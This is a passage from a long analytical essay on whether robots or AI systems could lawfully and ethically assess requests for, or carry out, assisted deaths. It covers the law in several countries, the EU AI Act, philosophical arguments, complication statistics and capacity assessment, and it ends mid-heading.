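Case B is the difficult one. The clinician who authorises the death and anyone who sets the robot going need an exemption, but the robot doesn't, because it can't commit homicide. If a doctor stands beside the patient and gives the command, a lawyer could argue that the robot is only an instrument and that the doctor has performed the act. Nobody seems to have tested that argument in court, and it becomes much weaker once the doctor leaves.

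In Western Australia, the practitioner must be satisfied about the patient's capacity and wishes at the time of administration, and a witness must be present. A practitioner who signs a form in the morning and leaves before the robot administers the drug can't meet the first requirement, however well the robot performs.

Canada's rule on immediate consent leads to much the same result, and its main exception makes the robot's task even harder. Under this exception, some patients whose death is reasonably foreseeable can agree in writing to receive assistance on a set day even if they lose capacity before then. The practitioner must not go ahead if the patient shows refusal or resistance by words, sounds or gestures, but involuntary movements in response to touch do not count as refusal. Telling the two apart can be hard even for an experienced clinician, and a robot working alone would have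 to do it with a patient who can no longer explain what they meant.

In the Netherlands, the argument is about the standard of care. Van Kolfschooten's *The prospects of using AI in euthanasia and physician-assisted suicide* (2025) examines the possible use of AI in Dutch practice to assess requests, carry out euthanasia and review cases afterwards. Van Kolfschooten doubts that a doctor who lets a machine carry out euthanasia has used "due medical care", and asks whether it would be fair to hold the doctor liable for an autonomous machine's actions. Using AI to help assess requests faces fewer obstacles, though Dutch medical guidelines expect the doctor to talk with the patient in person.

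Reviewing cases may be the easiest place to start. Dutch review committees received 8,720 reports in 2022, and their staff classed about 96% as straightforward. The law doesn't prescribe how to do that sorting, so software could help with it, but letting software decide the straightforward cases by itself would require a change in the law. An error in review wouldn't directly cause a death, but it could hide one that shouldn't have happened. The committees found only 13 cases in 2022 that broke the rules, so a system could be right about nearly every case and still miss all 13.

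Lawmakers can also deal with devices directly. The assisted dying bill that Kim Leadbeater introduced in the British House of Commons in October 2024 let a doctor prepare a device that the patient would use to take the drug. It required the patient to make the decision and perform the final act, and did not authorise the doctor to perform it. That wording allows case A and excludes B and C. It also avoids the need to define AI, because it specifies what the patient must do.

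### The EU AI Act and medical-device law

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sorts AI systems by risk. In a 2025 article, van Kolfschooten observes that the Act does not address systems designed specifically for euthanasia or assisted suicide. The Act's general rules still apply to such systems. Van Kolfschooten concludes that the Act does not prevent the use of AI in euthanasia but does set minimum standards.

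The Act bans some practices, including harmful manipulation and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities. Van Kolfschooten thinks that a system used by a health professional would probably fall outside these bans, partly because the Act makes an allowance for lawful medical treatment. That reasoning applies better to a Dutch hospital than to Nitschke's test, which he wants people to be able to take without a doctor. If such a test steered a vulnerable person towards death, its maker could not easily rely on the allowance for medical treatment.

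The rules for "high-risk" systems matter more in practice. High-risk systems include many AI medical devices and systems that public authorities use to decide who can receive essential services such as healthcare. A system that ruled on eligibility for assisted dying could fall into either group. When the rules take effect, developers of high-risk systems will have to use suitable data, manage risks and design the system so that people can oversee it. The overseers must be able to interrupt the system and be aware of automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output when they should question it.

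This would rule out case C if there were no human supervision. It might not rule it out under supervision, because the Act doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision. The oversight has to match the risk, and a regulator could reasonably demand a great deal of it when the decision is about someone's death. But the firm requirement that a human authorise the death comes from the assisted dying statutes.

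Medical-device law may impose stricter requirements. Under EU rules, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment belongs in the highest risk class if those decisions could cause death or irreversible harm. An independent body must assess it before it goes on sale. If hospitals used software to test patients' decision-making capacity before approving assisted deaths, that software might fall into this class.

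However, the rules cover only products with a medical purpose, and lawyers can disagree about whether ending a life at the patient's request counts as one. Swiss law has a similar limit. Mondaq's *Healthcare*, a guide to Swiss product rules, defines a medical device as a product, which can be software, that its maker intends for medical use or claims has one. Hürlimann's opinion for Exit International was that Sarco was not a medical device.

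A maker who avoids the medical rules still has to comply with ordinary product safety law, which exists to stop products from harming their users. A device for ending life can hardly meet that standard. On the day of the death at Merishausen, the Swiss interior minister, Elisabeth Baume-Schneider, told parliament that Sarco did not meet the product safety requirements. A separate online test of capacity doesn't physically harm anyone, so if its maker presented it as non-medical, it could reach the public with less independent checking than the same software would need in a hospital.

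## What is the case for letting a robot assist?

The philosophers Tonkens and Battisti have made the fullest case for letting a robot assist. Tonkens would let a robot judge the request and supply the means, while the patient performs the final act. Battisti would let an AI system deliver the drug. No one seems to have published a direct reply to either argument, though other writers have rejected the conclusion or raised doubts that bear on the premises.

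### Tonkens's argument

Tonkens set out the argument in a chapter of *Machine Medical Ethics* (2015), a collection that van Rysewyk and Pontier edited. It goes roughly like this:

1. Physician-assisted suicide is permissible under certain conditions, such as when a terminally ill patient in severe pain makes a sound request.
2. It is permissible to build robots that care for patients ("carebots").
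3. Help in dying is sometimes an important part of caring for older people.
4. Having a robot give that help adds no moral problem that carebots and assisting doctors don't already raise.
5. Therefore a carebot may help an eligible patient to die at that patient's sound request.

The robot would explain the diagnosis and prognosis, test whether the patient understood them, check that the patient could take the drug unaided, notify the next of kin, and supply the drug or a prescription. Tonkens calls the competence test "a sort of reverse Turing Test", since the machine questions the person rather than the other way round, as in Alan Turing's original test.

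This is close to the version of case A in which software decides whether the patient qualifies. Tonkens insists that the patient alone would take their own life. He would also keep some humans involved. Oregon's law requires more than one doctor to assess the patient, and he suggests the robot could replace one of them. So even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't justify case C, in which a robot both authorises the death and carries it out.

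Most of the chapter defends the claim that the swap adds no new problem. Tonkens goes through the same four principles that Obasa later used. On justice, he argues that a robot's criteria couldn't loosen over time unless people first loosened their own and then reprogrammed it. On personal autonomy, he thinks a robot might do better than many doctors. His example is a 15-day wait between request and prescription, which busy or reluctant doctors often exceed and a robot would not. On harm, he proposes testing prototypes in mock cases, with actors playing the patients. He accepts that there would be a very good reason to drop the project if the robots couldn't work safely and effectively.

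The point about loosening criteria is convincing for a robot that follows written rules, but less so for one that learns from past cases, because its standard for who qualifies may shift as the cases do. The next chapter of the same book, Blay Whitby's *Automating Medicine the Ethical Way*, warns that designers may build AI systems to adapt their behaviour on the job, and that nobody can then predict with any accuracy how they will perform.

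Whitby also doubts that a machine can simply take a person's place. Designers of aircraft automation assumed that it could, but researchers found that automation brought new kinds of error and concentrated pilots' work at certain moments. Whitby concludes that AI can't safely replace human expertise in medicine, partly because a faulty system may give a nearly right answer with a plausible explanation, and only a specialist is likely to notice the error. The human doctor in Tonkens's scheme would therefore have to find any mistake in a well-argued report as well as form a view of the patient.

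### Does permissibility carry over?

Two things can each be permissible but wrong in combination. A judge may own shares and may hear company disputes, but she shouldn't hear a dispute about a company whose shares she owns. Studying share ownership and judging separately wouldn't reveal that conflict.

Tonkens asks whether a robot-assisted death would be lonely or undignified. He answers that relatives could still be there and that engineers could program the robot to encourage or even require human company. He pays less attention to how depending on a carebot might affect a patient's request to die.

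Suppose an older woman lives with a carebot that feeds her, washes her and talks to her most days. Tonkens expects these robots to matter most in countries with too few human carers to provide acceptable, affordable care. That shortage would be the reason she has a robot, and it could also be part of the reason she wants to die, if she is lonely or thinks she costs too much. The robot would then have to judge whether her request was free of pressure, and the company running it might save money if she died. Human doctors can also have conflicts of interest, which is one reason many laws require an independent second opinion.

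A health service could avoid much of this by giving the two jobs to separate machines with separate operators. Tonkens allows for that, because he thinks there could be good reasons to build robots for assisted dying whatever one concludes about carebots in general. But the case would then depend on whether a machine could do this job well enough and whether anyone needs it to, rather than on the premise about carebots.

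### Is helping someone to die part of care?

Tonkens observes that it is no longer uncommon for palliative and hospice care to include helping people die in the way they choose. That may be true in some places, but it doesn't follow that every carer may do it. Surgery is also part of caring for older people, but a home help who is good at washing and feeding patients may not operate on them. A carebot would have to be competent specifically at helping people die, and critics doubt that it would be.

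Euthanasia can be considered care without being a duty. Van Kolfschooten points out in *The prospects of using AI in euthanasia and physician-assisted suicide* that nobody can force a Dutch doctor to perform euthanasia, and that most doctors there are open to this "exceptional medical act" out of beneficence. Belgian law doesn't make euthanasia a duty either. A robot that never declined an eligible patient would give patients in either country more than they now have a legal right to.

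Tonkens has since asked whether robots and AI could make assisted dying more ethical, and whether thinking about them should lead people to reconsider if assisted dying belongs in medicine. Nitschke would say that it doesn't. But if assisted dying left medicine, the 2015 argument could no longer justify a carebot's help with a death on the grounds that such help is part of medical care. Defenders would have to rely on personal autonomy, and they would still need a way to establish that the choice was the person's own.

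### Patients without a willing doctor

Tonkens thinks access to help in dying is perhaps the strongest reason to consider these robots. He quotes a 1997 brief in which Ronald Dworkin and other philosophers argued that some patients have a right only to "the help of a willing doctor" in dying. On their view, the state may not forbid this help, but patients may not compel a doctor to give it. Tonkens calls this the willing physician clause. A robot without moral or religious objections would always be willing, so patients could get help without any doctor having to act against conscience.

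The number of people this could affect has grown. White (2025) estimates in *Research handbook on voluntary assisted dying law, regulation and practice* that assisted dying is available in jurisdictions with half a billion people. These jurisdictions include every Australian state, 11 jurisdictions in the United States, and Colombia, Peru, Ecuador and Cuba. Tonkens's 2015 list of such jurisdictions was much shorter. But legal access doesn't guarantee that a patient will find a doctor willing to provide assisted dying.

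In the Netherlands, for example, each year more patients with psychiatric illnesses ask for help to die, and psychiatrists often refuse. According to van Kolfschooten, these patients accounted for 115 of the assisted deaths that doctors reported in 2022, or 1.3%. The figures don't show how many eligible patients went without help because psychiatrists refused them.

How much a robot should change this depends on why doctors refuse. Tonkens argues that conscientious objectors think no patient should qualify, rather than that a particular patient doesn't. If so, whether a patient gets help depends on which doctor they happen to have, which seems unfair, and a robot could remove that unfairness. But a psychiatrist may also refuse because the wish to die looks like a symptom of the illness, which is a judgement about this patient. If a robot were always available to assist, patients could go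 to it after either kind of refusal. A fair scheme would at least have to make doctors record their reasons, so that the next assessor knew whether a colleague had objected to assisted dying in general or doubted this request.

The robot would also need willing people to approve it, install it, maintain it and supply the drugs. Tonkens himself notes that the objection to hastening death extends to nurses and pharmacists. A religious hospital might refuse to have the robot at all. Still, a small willing team with a robot could serve many more patients than one willing doctor could, which might improve access a good deal.

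Health services can also improve access without a robot. A Dutch patient whose own doctor refuses euthanasia can turn to Expertisecentrum Euthanasie, a specialist organisation that considers such requests. Other services could fund travelling teams or require objecting doctors to refer patients to someone else. Under these measures, doctors can still refuse and a human still assesses the request. The argument from access favours a robot only where a service has tried them and still can't find enough people, and even there it supports adding one only for patients who would otherwise have nobody.

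### A burden on doctors, or a useful check?

Tonkens expects that many doctors willing to help would be glad if something else took over, because they regret "dirtying their hands", though he says this is an empirical question. *Assisted or Hastened Death* (2012) observes that most arguments about assisted dying haven't considered what it is like for a practitioner to take part in the decision and then the death.

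Van Kolfschooten cites two Dutch studies from 2016. In one, a cross-sectional survey with a sample of 3,000, doctors commonly reported that preparing and performing euthanasia was an emotional burden, for example because they worried about administering the drugs. In the other, researchers interviewed 17 psychiatrists in depth and found psychiatrists particularly reluctant to perform assisted deaths, and more reluctant than in earlier years. This may be because psychiatrists do little physical medicine, but the 17 gave very different reasons for supporting or rejecting requests.

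The survey makes it plausible that the burden is widespread, but it was taken at one time, so it can't establish how long the burden lasts. The interviews are better evidence of the range of reasons than of how many psychiatrists share each one. Neither study shows that doctors would feel better with a robot. A robot could plausibly relieve the worry about administering the drugs, but in case B a doctor would still have to decide that the patient may die. Some doctors might find it harder to sign the authorisation and leave than to stay and administer the drugs themselves.

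Le (2022), in *AI-assisted euthanasia and the issue of autonomy*, argues that sparing doctors the act of killing also benefits patients, because people gain autonomy when their choices affect others less. But a person's death affects relatives and others as well as the doctor who assists, and relatives would grieve just as much if a machine did it. It's also not obvious that a doctor's distress limits the patient's freedom, since it may lead the doctor to ask once more whether the patient wants to die.

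Relieving the doctor of having to end a life could harm the patient. A doctor who must perform the act has a strong personal reason to be sure about the request. If a machine will perform it, approving the death is easier, and the doctor may be less inclined to pursue a small doubt. Jones worries about this kind of "moral distance" and adds that relying too much on autonomous AI could erode the attentiveness and empathy that good doctors need.

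These warnings are reasonable, but they are predictions, which researchers could test by comparing how carefully doctors assess requests in places where they perform the act and places where they only prescribe. Distress also has flaws as a safeguard. It can lead a doctor to delay or refuse when the patient clearly qualifies, and it may fade with repetition. A second assessor with enough time to talk to the patient would be a more dependable check and wouldn't require anyone to suffer. In case B, a service could require two such assessments before a robot acted.

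### Battisti's argument

Battisti proposes a bigger change than Tonkens does. He explains how AI could be useful in assisted dying, then examines who is morally and legally responsible to argue that AI-assisted suicide (AIAS) is a category of its own, distinct from euthanasia and from assisted dying as people now understand it. He finds AIAS preferable on the usual arguments for each existing practice and concludes that it should replace both wherever feasible, because it deals with several ethical and practical problems that they leave open.

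Whether AIAS needs its own category depends on what the AI does. If it only carries out the patient's command, it is a tool, and "assisted suicide" already describes the death. If it decides whether or when to go ahead, its role is closer to that of a doctor who performs euthanasia.

A machine that could only refuse or stop might remain the patient's tool rather than become a second agent. Some cars, for example, have a lock that stops the engine from starting until the driver passes a breath test, but the driver is still the one driving once the car is moving. If the machine could also take an unclear answer as a yes, choose the moment, or respond to a complication with a new step of its own, the death would depend on its judgement as well as the patient's.

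The same distinction affects the comparison with existing practice. Going through the usual arguments one at a time gives a mixed result:

| Usual argument | Favours | Does it apply when AI delivers the drug? |
|---|---|---|
| The patient's own final act is good evidence that they mean it | Assisted suicide | Less so, if a spoken request is enough |
| Nobody else has to kill the patient | Assisted suicide | Yes, in that no other human performs the act |
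| The patient controls the timing and can stop | Assisted suicide | Only if the machine reliably recognises a change of mind |
| People too disabled to perform the act aren't excluded | Euthanasia | Yes |
| A skilled person can deal with complications | Euthanasia | Only if the machine can, or a clinician stays |
| The patient doesn't have to carry out the act themselves | Euthanasia | Yes |

So AIAS does combine some advantages of both practices. A paralysed patient could use it, and no doctor would have to perform the act.

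It could also combine their weaknesses. Saying yes takes less resolve than performing the final act, and people sometimes say yes because they think others want to hear it. Euthanasia laws allow this risk but rely on a doctor who has talked with the patient and can notice when a yes doesn't sound right. With AIAS, the patient might not have to act, and there might be no doctor listening. Designers could require a deliberate physical action from every patient capable of one, but for those patients AIAS would then be very close to ordinary assisted suicide. Some paralysed patients might not need AI either, if they could operate a simpler device, which was the open question in the Italian case.

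Replacing existing methods is the hardest step to defend. Even if AIAS were better for most patients, some would want a doctor they had known for years to help them die, and some doctors would want to do that. Tonkens asks only that robots be available. Perhaps Battisti's "wherever feasible" allows for patients who refuse the machine, but AIAS would then be an additional option and not really a replacement.

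Replacing doctors completely would also make it harder to go back. Whitby describes how pilots had to train to take control from a faulty autopilot after bad autopilot inputs contributed to a small number of accidents and incidents. If machines carried out every assisted death, doctors would gradually lose the experience they needed to step in. Researchers would also have no current human practice to compare the machines with, so it would be difficult to tell whether switching had been the right choice.

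## Would a machine cause less suffering?

A patient with a willing doctor might still prefer a machine if it made the death itself easier. Doctors can be tired, nervous or out of practice, whereas a machine can check a measurement every few seconds for hours without a lapse. This is the argument from precision, and people make a similar one for autonomous weapons. In medicine, its strength depends on how often assisted deaths go wrong now and whether machines do comparable tasks better than clinicians.

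### How often do assisted deaths go wrong?

The best-known figures are Dutch and about thirty years old. In *Clinical problems with the performance of euthanasia and physician-assisted suicide*, Groenewoud, van der Heide and colleagues (2000) analysed 649 cases from two studies, dated 1990–91 and 1995–96. They counted complications, such as vomiting or sudden muscle jerks, separately from problems with completion, in which the patient took longer than expected to die, never fell into a coma, or fell into one and then woke. Both kinds of problem were more than twice as common when the doctor had intended to assist a suicide as when the doctor had intended to perform euthanasia.

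In 21 of the 114 intended assisted suicides, the doctor eventually gave the drug, so the death became euthanasia. Twelve of these doctors stepped in because of a problem with completion, and five because the patient couldn't take all of the drug. Having someone in the room who could make a new decision protected the patients. A device that only carries out the patient's command, as in case A, couldn't make one.

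Practice has changed since the 1990s, so recent official reports are a better guide to current complication rates, but they are incomplete. Oregon's law requires the patient to perform the final act. Oregon Health Authority's *Oregon Death with Dignity Act 2025 Data Summary* (2026) records 400 deaths under the law in 2025, but has information on complications for only 120 of them. Seven of those 120 patients had complications. In Western Australia, clinicians perform the final act in most cases and must report any complications. Voluntary Assisted Dying Board Western Australia's *Annual Report 2024–25* (2025) lists 18 complications in 451 deaths.

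| Place and period | Who was to perform the final act | Deaths | Complications | Delayed or incomplete deaths | Gaps in the reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, 1990s | Patient | 114 | 7% | 16% | Old data |
| Netherlands, 1990s | Doctor | 535 | 3% | 6% | Old data |
| Oregon, 2025 | Patient | 400 | 5.8% of known cases | No rate given; the longest took 123 hours | Complications unknown for 280 deaths |
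| Western Australia, 2024–25 | Clinician | 451 | 4.0% | No rate given; the longest took under five hours | Clinicians report on their own work |
| Western Australia, 2024–25 | Patient | 29 | No data | No data | The Board doesn't collect them |

Oregon's true complication rate could be much higher than 5.8%, or under 2% if none of the 280 unknown cases involved a complication. Clinicians were present at only 124 of the deaths, which probably explains most of the missing information. Those deaths may also differ from the rest, because a clinician can prevent some problems and notice others that a family might miss. The United States Conference of Catholic Bishops, which opposes assisted suicide, points out that Washington State stopped reporting complications in 2019.

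The definitions also differ. Groenewoud and colleagues counted difficulty inserting an intravenous line as a technical problem, while Western Australia counts it as a complication. Excluding the six problems with intravenous lines, Western Australia's complication rate falls to 2.7%, close to the Dutch figure for euthanasia.

A robot that never had trouble with a vein would have prevented at most those six cases, a third of the 18 complications. The others included vomiting, a seizure, coughing and a delayed loss of consciousness, which depend partly on how the patient's body responds. A machine might help with some of these, but it would need to do more than work with a steadier hand. The Western Australian reports also don't show how much each patient suffered. Trouble assembling a syringe counts as a complication even if the patient never notices it.

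### Machines that control anaesthesia

An anaesthetist also has to make a patient unconscious and keep them free from distress, so automated anaesthesia is a useful comparison. *Recent advances in the technology of anesthesia*, a 2020 review, describes closed-loop systems that automate this work. In a typical system, sensors on the patient's forehead pick up electrical activity in the brain, and a monitor converts it into a number from 0 to 100. Lower numbers mean deeper unconsciousness. The system compares the number with the anaesthetist's target, adjusts the flow of the drug, and repeats this throughout the operation. Without the system, the anaesthetist watches the monitor and makes the adjustments.

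Closed-loop systems have done well in trials for more than a decade. Liu, Li and colleagues (2015), in *Closed-Loop Control Better than Open-Loop Control*, randomly assigned 180 surgical patients at three centres and found that the automatic system controlled anaesthesia better. *Artificial Intelligence in Perioperative Planning and Management of Liver Resection* summarises another multicentre trial, in which the automatic system kept 242 patients within ten points of the target for considerably longer than manual control did.

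More recent systems control several things at once. The system tested in *Anesthesia Management via an Automated Control System*, a 2023 trial, managed sedation, pain relief and muscle relaxation. Patients had adequate anaesthesia for 87% of the time under automatic control and 65% under anaesthetists, with no serious adverse events. A 2024 trial in 120 preschool children, *Clinical evaluation of bispectral index‐guided closed‐loop infusion*, found a smaller difference, with 80% under automatic control and 74% under anaesthetists. The children in the automatic group typically spent about half as much time too lightly anaesthetised.

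The newest evidence is about blood pressure. *Closed-loop vasopressor systems for hemodynamic control in perioperative and critical care settings*, a July 2026 meta-analysis, pooled five randomised trials with 176 patients. Compared with manual control, automatic control increased the share of time that blood pressure stayed in the target range by about 34 percentage points. The benefit varied a lot between trials, so another hospital might see a much smaller one.

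Automation doesn't always help. *Clinical efficacy and safety*, a 2025 trial during burn surgery, tested a system that automatically adjusted pain relief according to the body's measured response to painful stimuli. Patients were at the target depth of unconsciousness 37% of the time with the system and 43% with standard care, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Patients in both groups were too deeply unconscious more than half the time.

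These percentages measure how long a number stayed in range, which is only indirect evidence of suffering. The trials are also too small to rule out rare disasters. Even if none of 180 patients came to serious harm, the true rate could plausibly be as high as one in 60.

### Robots that find veins

Robots that draw blood have been tested on many more people. In the largest study, *Clinical application of a fully automated blood collection robot* (2023), a robot drew blood from 5,628 of the 5,966 patients whose skin it punctured, or 94.3%. Of the 6,255 patients who had volunteered, the researchers excluded 164 with tattoos or scars on the arm, 75 changed their minds, and the robot rejected 50. The success rate among all volunteers was 90%.

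In August 2026 the FDA authorised Aletta, the first standalone robot in the United States that can draw blood without an operator's hands on it. A supervisor trained in drawing blood must oversee it, but can oversee up to three machines at once. *Performance, safety, and patient experience of an autonomous robotic phlebotomy device* (Giesen et al., 2026) describes a trial of Aletta on 1,633 patients at three Dutch outpatient departments. According to CLP Magazine, 0.6% of patients had an adverse event, all mild, and 90% said the robot hurt no more than a blood draw by a person. Giesen is chief medical officer of Vitestro, the company that makes Aletta, so a trial by an independent team would be useful.

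Deswal (2024) reported in *Vitestro’s robotic blood drawing device meets trial endpoints* that an earlier phase of the same research programme had a success rate of 95%. Albert quotes a doctor at Northwestern Memorial Hospital in Chicago who says its human staff succeed on the first attempt about 92% of the time. The robot therefore seems at least as good as trained people on the patients it accepts, though the two figures come from different patients in different hospitals. epocrates' *First autonomous blood draw robot authorized by FDA* (2026) notes that a human still has to treat anyone the device screens out.

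### How far do these results transfer?

Nobody has published a trial of a robot-assisted death. The nearest evidence comes from patients unlike those who ask for an assisted death. Patient Care Online (2026) points out that the announcement of Aletta's authorisation doesn't establish how well the robot works in hospitalised patients or people who need specialised access to their veins. In Western Australia, most people who had an assisted death had cancer, and a third of the deaths that clinicians performed took place on public hospital wards. Long illness and repeated treatment can make veins hard to find. The patients a robot would reject may be the ones clinicians also struggle with, in which case its success with everyone else wouldn't reduce complications much.

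In ordinary care, someone can usually correct an error. If a robot misses a vein, a nurse tries the other arm, and if a patient is too lightly anaesthetised, the system or the anaesthetist adjusts the drug. In an assisted death, a failed needle also does little harm if nobody has given the drug yet. Once the drug is given, a fault could leave the patient injured or distressed but still alive, and perhaps unable to say whether to continue. The anaesthesia trials don't test how a machine would handle this. Their systems are designed to keep a patient stable until the patient wakes up, and an anaesthetist is there to take over. The trials offer some support for a supervised robot in case B, but hardly any for one working alone.

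Researchers could in principle run a trial of assisted deaths where the law allowed the robot. By a standard calculation, they would need about 1,140 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in complications from 4% to 2%. That is about five years of clinician-performed deaths in Western Australia at the 2024–25 rate. Wrongful authorisations would be far harder to study. Detecting a rise from one to two in every 1,000 deaths would require more than 23,000 patients in each group and a reliable way to recognise a wrongful authorisation afterwards. A trial could therefore show that a robot reduced complications but fail to detect an increase in wrongful authorisations.

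### Forty easier deaths and one wrongful death

Suppose that clinicians authorise and perform 1,000 assisted deaths, and 60 involve complications. A machine that did both jobs would reduce that number to 20, but would wrongly authorise one more person than the clinicians. These figures are invented and favour the machine, since clinicians in Western Australia report a complication rate below 60 in 1,000. Would 40 fewer deaths with complications justify one more wrongful authorisation?

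A utilitarian would weigh the suffering prevented against the life lost. If each complication caused half an hour of distress, the machine would prevent 20 hours of distress. If the person who died wrongly would have lived another six months, they lost about 4,400 hours. To justify using the machine, each hour of distress would have to be at least 220 times as bad as an hour of that person's life was good. If each complication lasted a full day, the ratio would drop below five to one, and a utilitarian might well choose the machine if the person's remaining months would have been very hard. But some patients have much longer to live than six months, particularly where the law doesn't require a terminal illness. Prognoses can also be wrong. In Oregon, where patients must have a prognosis of six months or less, 24 of the 400 people who died under the law in 2025 had lived more than six months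 after receiving their prescription.

Many people would reject this calculation altogether. The 40 patients had chosen to die and could accept a known risk that something would go wrong. The person the machine wrongly authorised had made no valid choice to die, so they had not accepted the risk of dying by mistake.

A defender of the machine could reply that medicine often accepts trades like this. Surgeons offer operations that help most patients and kill a few, and patients agree because each of them expects to benefit. If everyone who asked for an assisted death had a 4% lower chance of a complication and a 0.1% higher chance of dying wrongly, some might accept the machine on the same terms. But the two risks wouldn't fall on the same people. A patient with a clear mind and a settled wish would get the benefit with almost no risk of a wrongful authorisation. Most of the added danger would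 fall on people who were confused, under pressure or unsure, and they are the least able to agree to it.

Refusing the machine would also cause suffering, because 40 people would have complications that it could have prevented. Human assessors also make mistakes, and a machine that made fewer would change the comparison. Whether any machine could do so depends on how accurately it can judge capacity and consent. In this example, though, nobody has to choose between the 40 patients and the one, because the gain and the loss come from different steps.

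| Who authorises | Who performs | Complications in 1,000 deaths | Additional wrongful authorisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician | Clinician | 60 | 0 |
| Machine | Machine (case C) | 20 | 1 |
| Machine | Clinician | 60 | 1 |
| Clinician | Machine (case B) | 20 | 0 |

The machine prevents complications because it performs the act well, but its poor judgement in authorising the act adds a wrongful death. Case B prevents the same complications without the added death. A defender of case C would have to show that machines authorise the act at least as well as clinicians do, and precision in performing it is not evidence of that.

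The zero for case B assumes that the clinician stays, since a robot working alone could miss a patient's change of mind. The clinicians in the comparison should also have the best training and equipment available. If a better way of finding veins would prevent most line problems, a hospital could adopt it without having a robot perform the act.

### What can't precision relieve?

The step that ends the patient's life is usually a small part of dying. The median time between a patient's first request and their death was 24 days in both Oregon in 2025 and Western Australia in 2024–25. A more precise machine wouldn't make those weeks easier. In Western Australia that year, 218 patients died before anyone could carry out the assisted death. The state's board also received 36 written accounts from patients, relatives and others involved. Most included praise, but 20 described difficulties in getting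 access to assisted dying. People who write to a board may not be typical, so these accounts can't show how common the difficulties were.

Physical pain is also only one of the reasons people request help to die. In Oregon, 89% of those who had an assisted death in 2025 were concerned about losing autonomy, and 89% about being less able to do the things that made life enjoyable. Loss of dignity was a concern for 65%, being a burden on family, friends or caregivers for 40%, and inadequate pain control, or the fear of it, for 37%. Death ends all these concerns whether or not a machine performs the act, but a machine's precision does nothing to ease them beforehand. Better pain relief, more help at home or a frank conversation with their family might help some of these patients.

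A precise machine with a good record might reassure people who worry that something will go wrong, although others would find the machine itself frightening. In Western Australia, 61% of the patients who chose to have a clinician administer the drug had expressed concerns about doing it themselves. A machine can't relieve a patient's fear of death or regret over a quarrel with a son.

Loneliness depends largely on who else is in the room. Relatives who wrote to the Western Australian board described singing together and holding hands at the end, and they could do the same beside a robot. A robot that looked after the equipment might leave a clinician freer to talk to the patient. An editorial on automated anaesthesia, cited in the burn surgery trial, expresses a similar hope that anaesthetists will have more time for more important work. But a health service might use the robot to employ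 fewer clinicians. If it let one clinician oversee three assisted deaths at once, as the FDA allows one supervisor to oversee three blood-drawing robots, a frightened patient might have to wait for someone to talk to.

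## Can a machine judge that someone has chosen death?

A robot could perform the final act perfectly and still kill someone it shouldn't if the authorisation were mistaken. Before anyone helps a patient to die, somebody has to find out whether the patient is able to make this decision, whether other people are pushing them towards it, and whether the wish comes from an illness that doctors could treat. Clinicians learn most of this by talking to the patient. Language models, the AI behind chatbots, can now hold long conversations too, so it's reasonable to ask whether one could do the assessment.

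### How clinicians test capacity

Most formal tests of decision-making capacity assess four abilities described by Thomas Grisso and Paul Appelbaum. A woman with motor neurone disease who asks for help to die shows understanding if she can explain in her own words what the disease will probably do and what palliative care could offer. She shows appreciation if she accepts that this applies to her. A patient who could recite the prognosis but was convinced that the hospital had mixed up her scans would fail on appreciation. The woman shows reasoning if she compares the options and reaches a conclusion that follows from what matters to her. She also has to express a choice, by speech or some other means.

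The MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Treatment (MacCAT-T) is a widely used interview based on these abilities. The clinician describes the illness and a proposed treatment, then asks the patient to explain them back and give reasons for their choice. Trained researchers interviewed patients by telephone in *Decision-making capacity, distress and decisional conflicts of patients with advanced cancer*, a study at two German hospitals. A machine could plausibly run such an interview.

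Capacity applies to a particular decision, and a poor memory doesn't necessarily remove it. *Medical Decision‐Making Capacity in Early‐Stage Alzheimer Patients* used the MacCAT-T to compare people with early-stage Alzheimer's disease with healthy people. The patients scored lower on understanding, but the study found no significant difference in appreciation, reasoning or making a choice.

None of the existing tools for assessing decision-making capacity was designed for a request to die. In *Assessment of decisional capacity*, Kupsch, Gather and colleagues (2025) found 23 instruments for testing capacity to consent to treatment and examined five closely. They concluded that none could be used for assisted suicide without limitations or changes. The tools are meant for patients who are ill and choosing between treatments. In Germany, the right to assisted suicide doesn't depend on illness,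 so an applicant may have no diagnosis to understand or treatments to compare.

Changing the wording of the questions may not be enough. Gareth Owen, a professor at King's College London, argues that deciding to end one's life differs from deciding on treatment, and that assessors need to be clear which decision they are testing (King's College London, *Should Assisted Dying be considered a "treatment"?*, 2026). In *Capacity to end one's own life?* (2024), Owen describes the field as only "at the foothills" of knowing how to define this capacity and assess it reliably. Engineers therefore have no finished test to automate.

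### Looking for pressure and depression

A patient can have all four abilities and still be under pressure. Clinicians usually try to see the patient alone for part of the assessment. They might ask who first raised the idea, who provides the care and what the family thinks. Two of the tools that Kupsch and colleagues examined include direct questions about pressure. One of them, the Swiss U-Doc, also covers the patient's emotions, values and life history, and its form includes a reminder for assessors to reflect on their own biases and conflicts of interest.

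Mild impairment and mild pressure can be more serious together than either is alone. Parallel Parliament's *Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill (Seventh sitting) Debate* (2025) records evidence to British MPs about people who have low mood or a slight cognitive problem that falls short of a diagnosis, and who also feel intense loyalty to a relative. The relative often means no harm. Software that scored capacity and coercion separately could pass such a person on both, because the problem lies in how the impairment and the pressure interact.

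Depression is hard to recognize in people with cancer because cancer can also cause weight loss, exhaustion and poor sleep. Clinicians therefore pay more attention to hopelessness, guilt and loss of interest in people the patient loves. They also ask whether the wish to die came before the low mood, and whether anyone has treated the depression properly.

Finding that a patient is depressed doesn't settle whether they have capacity. Shaw, Trachsel and Elger (2018), in *Assessment of decision-making capacity in patients requesting assisted suicide*, argue that it is wrong to assume that depressed patients can't consent. The psychiatrist John Peteet, quoted in Psychiatric News' *Measuring Capacity in Cases of Physician-Assisted Dying*, thinks that full capacity in these cases has an emotional element as well as a cognitive one. Both can be right, because one depressed patient may have wanted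 an assisted death since long before the depression began, while another may be able to list the options accurately but be unable to imagine enjoying anything again. An assessor has to work out how the depression affects the decision, which is harder than detecting it.

This judgment is hard even for psychiatrists. *Evaluation of Competence to Consent to Assisted Suicide* cites an older survey of psychiatrists in Oregon, in which only 6% were very confident about assessing patients who request assisted suicide and 43% were somewhat confident.

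### How far do clinicians agree?

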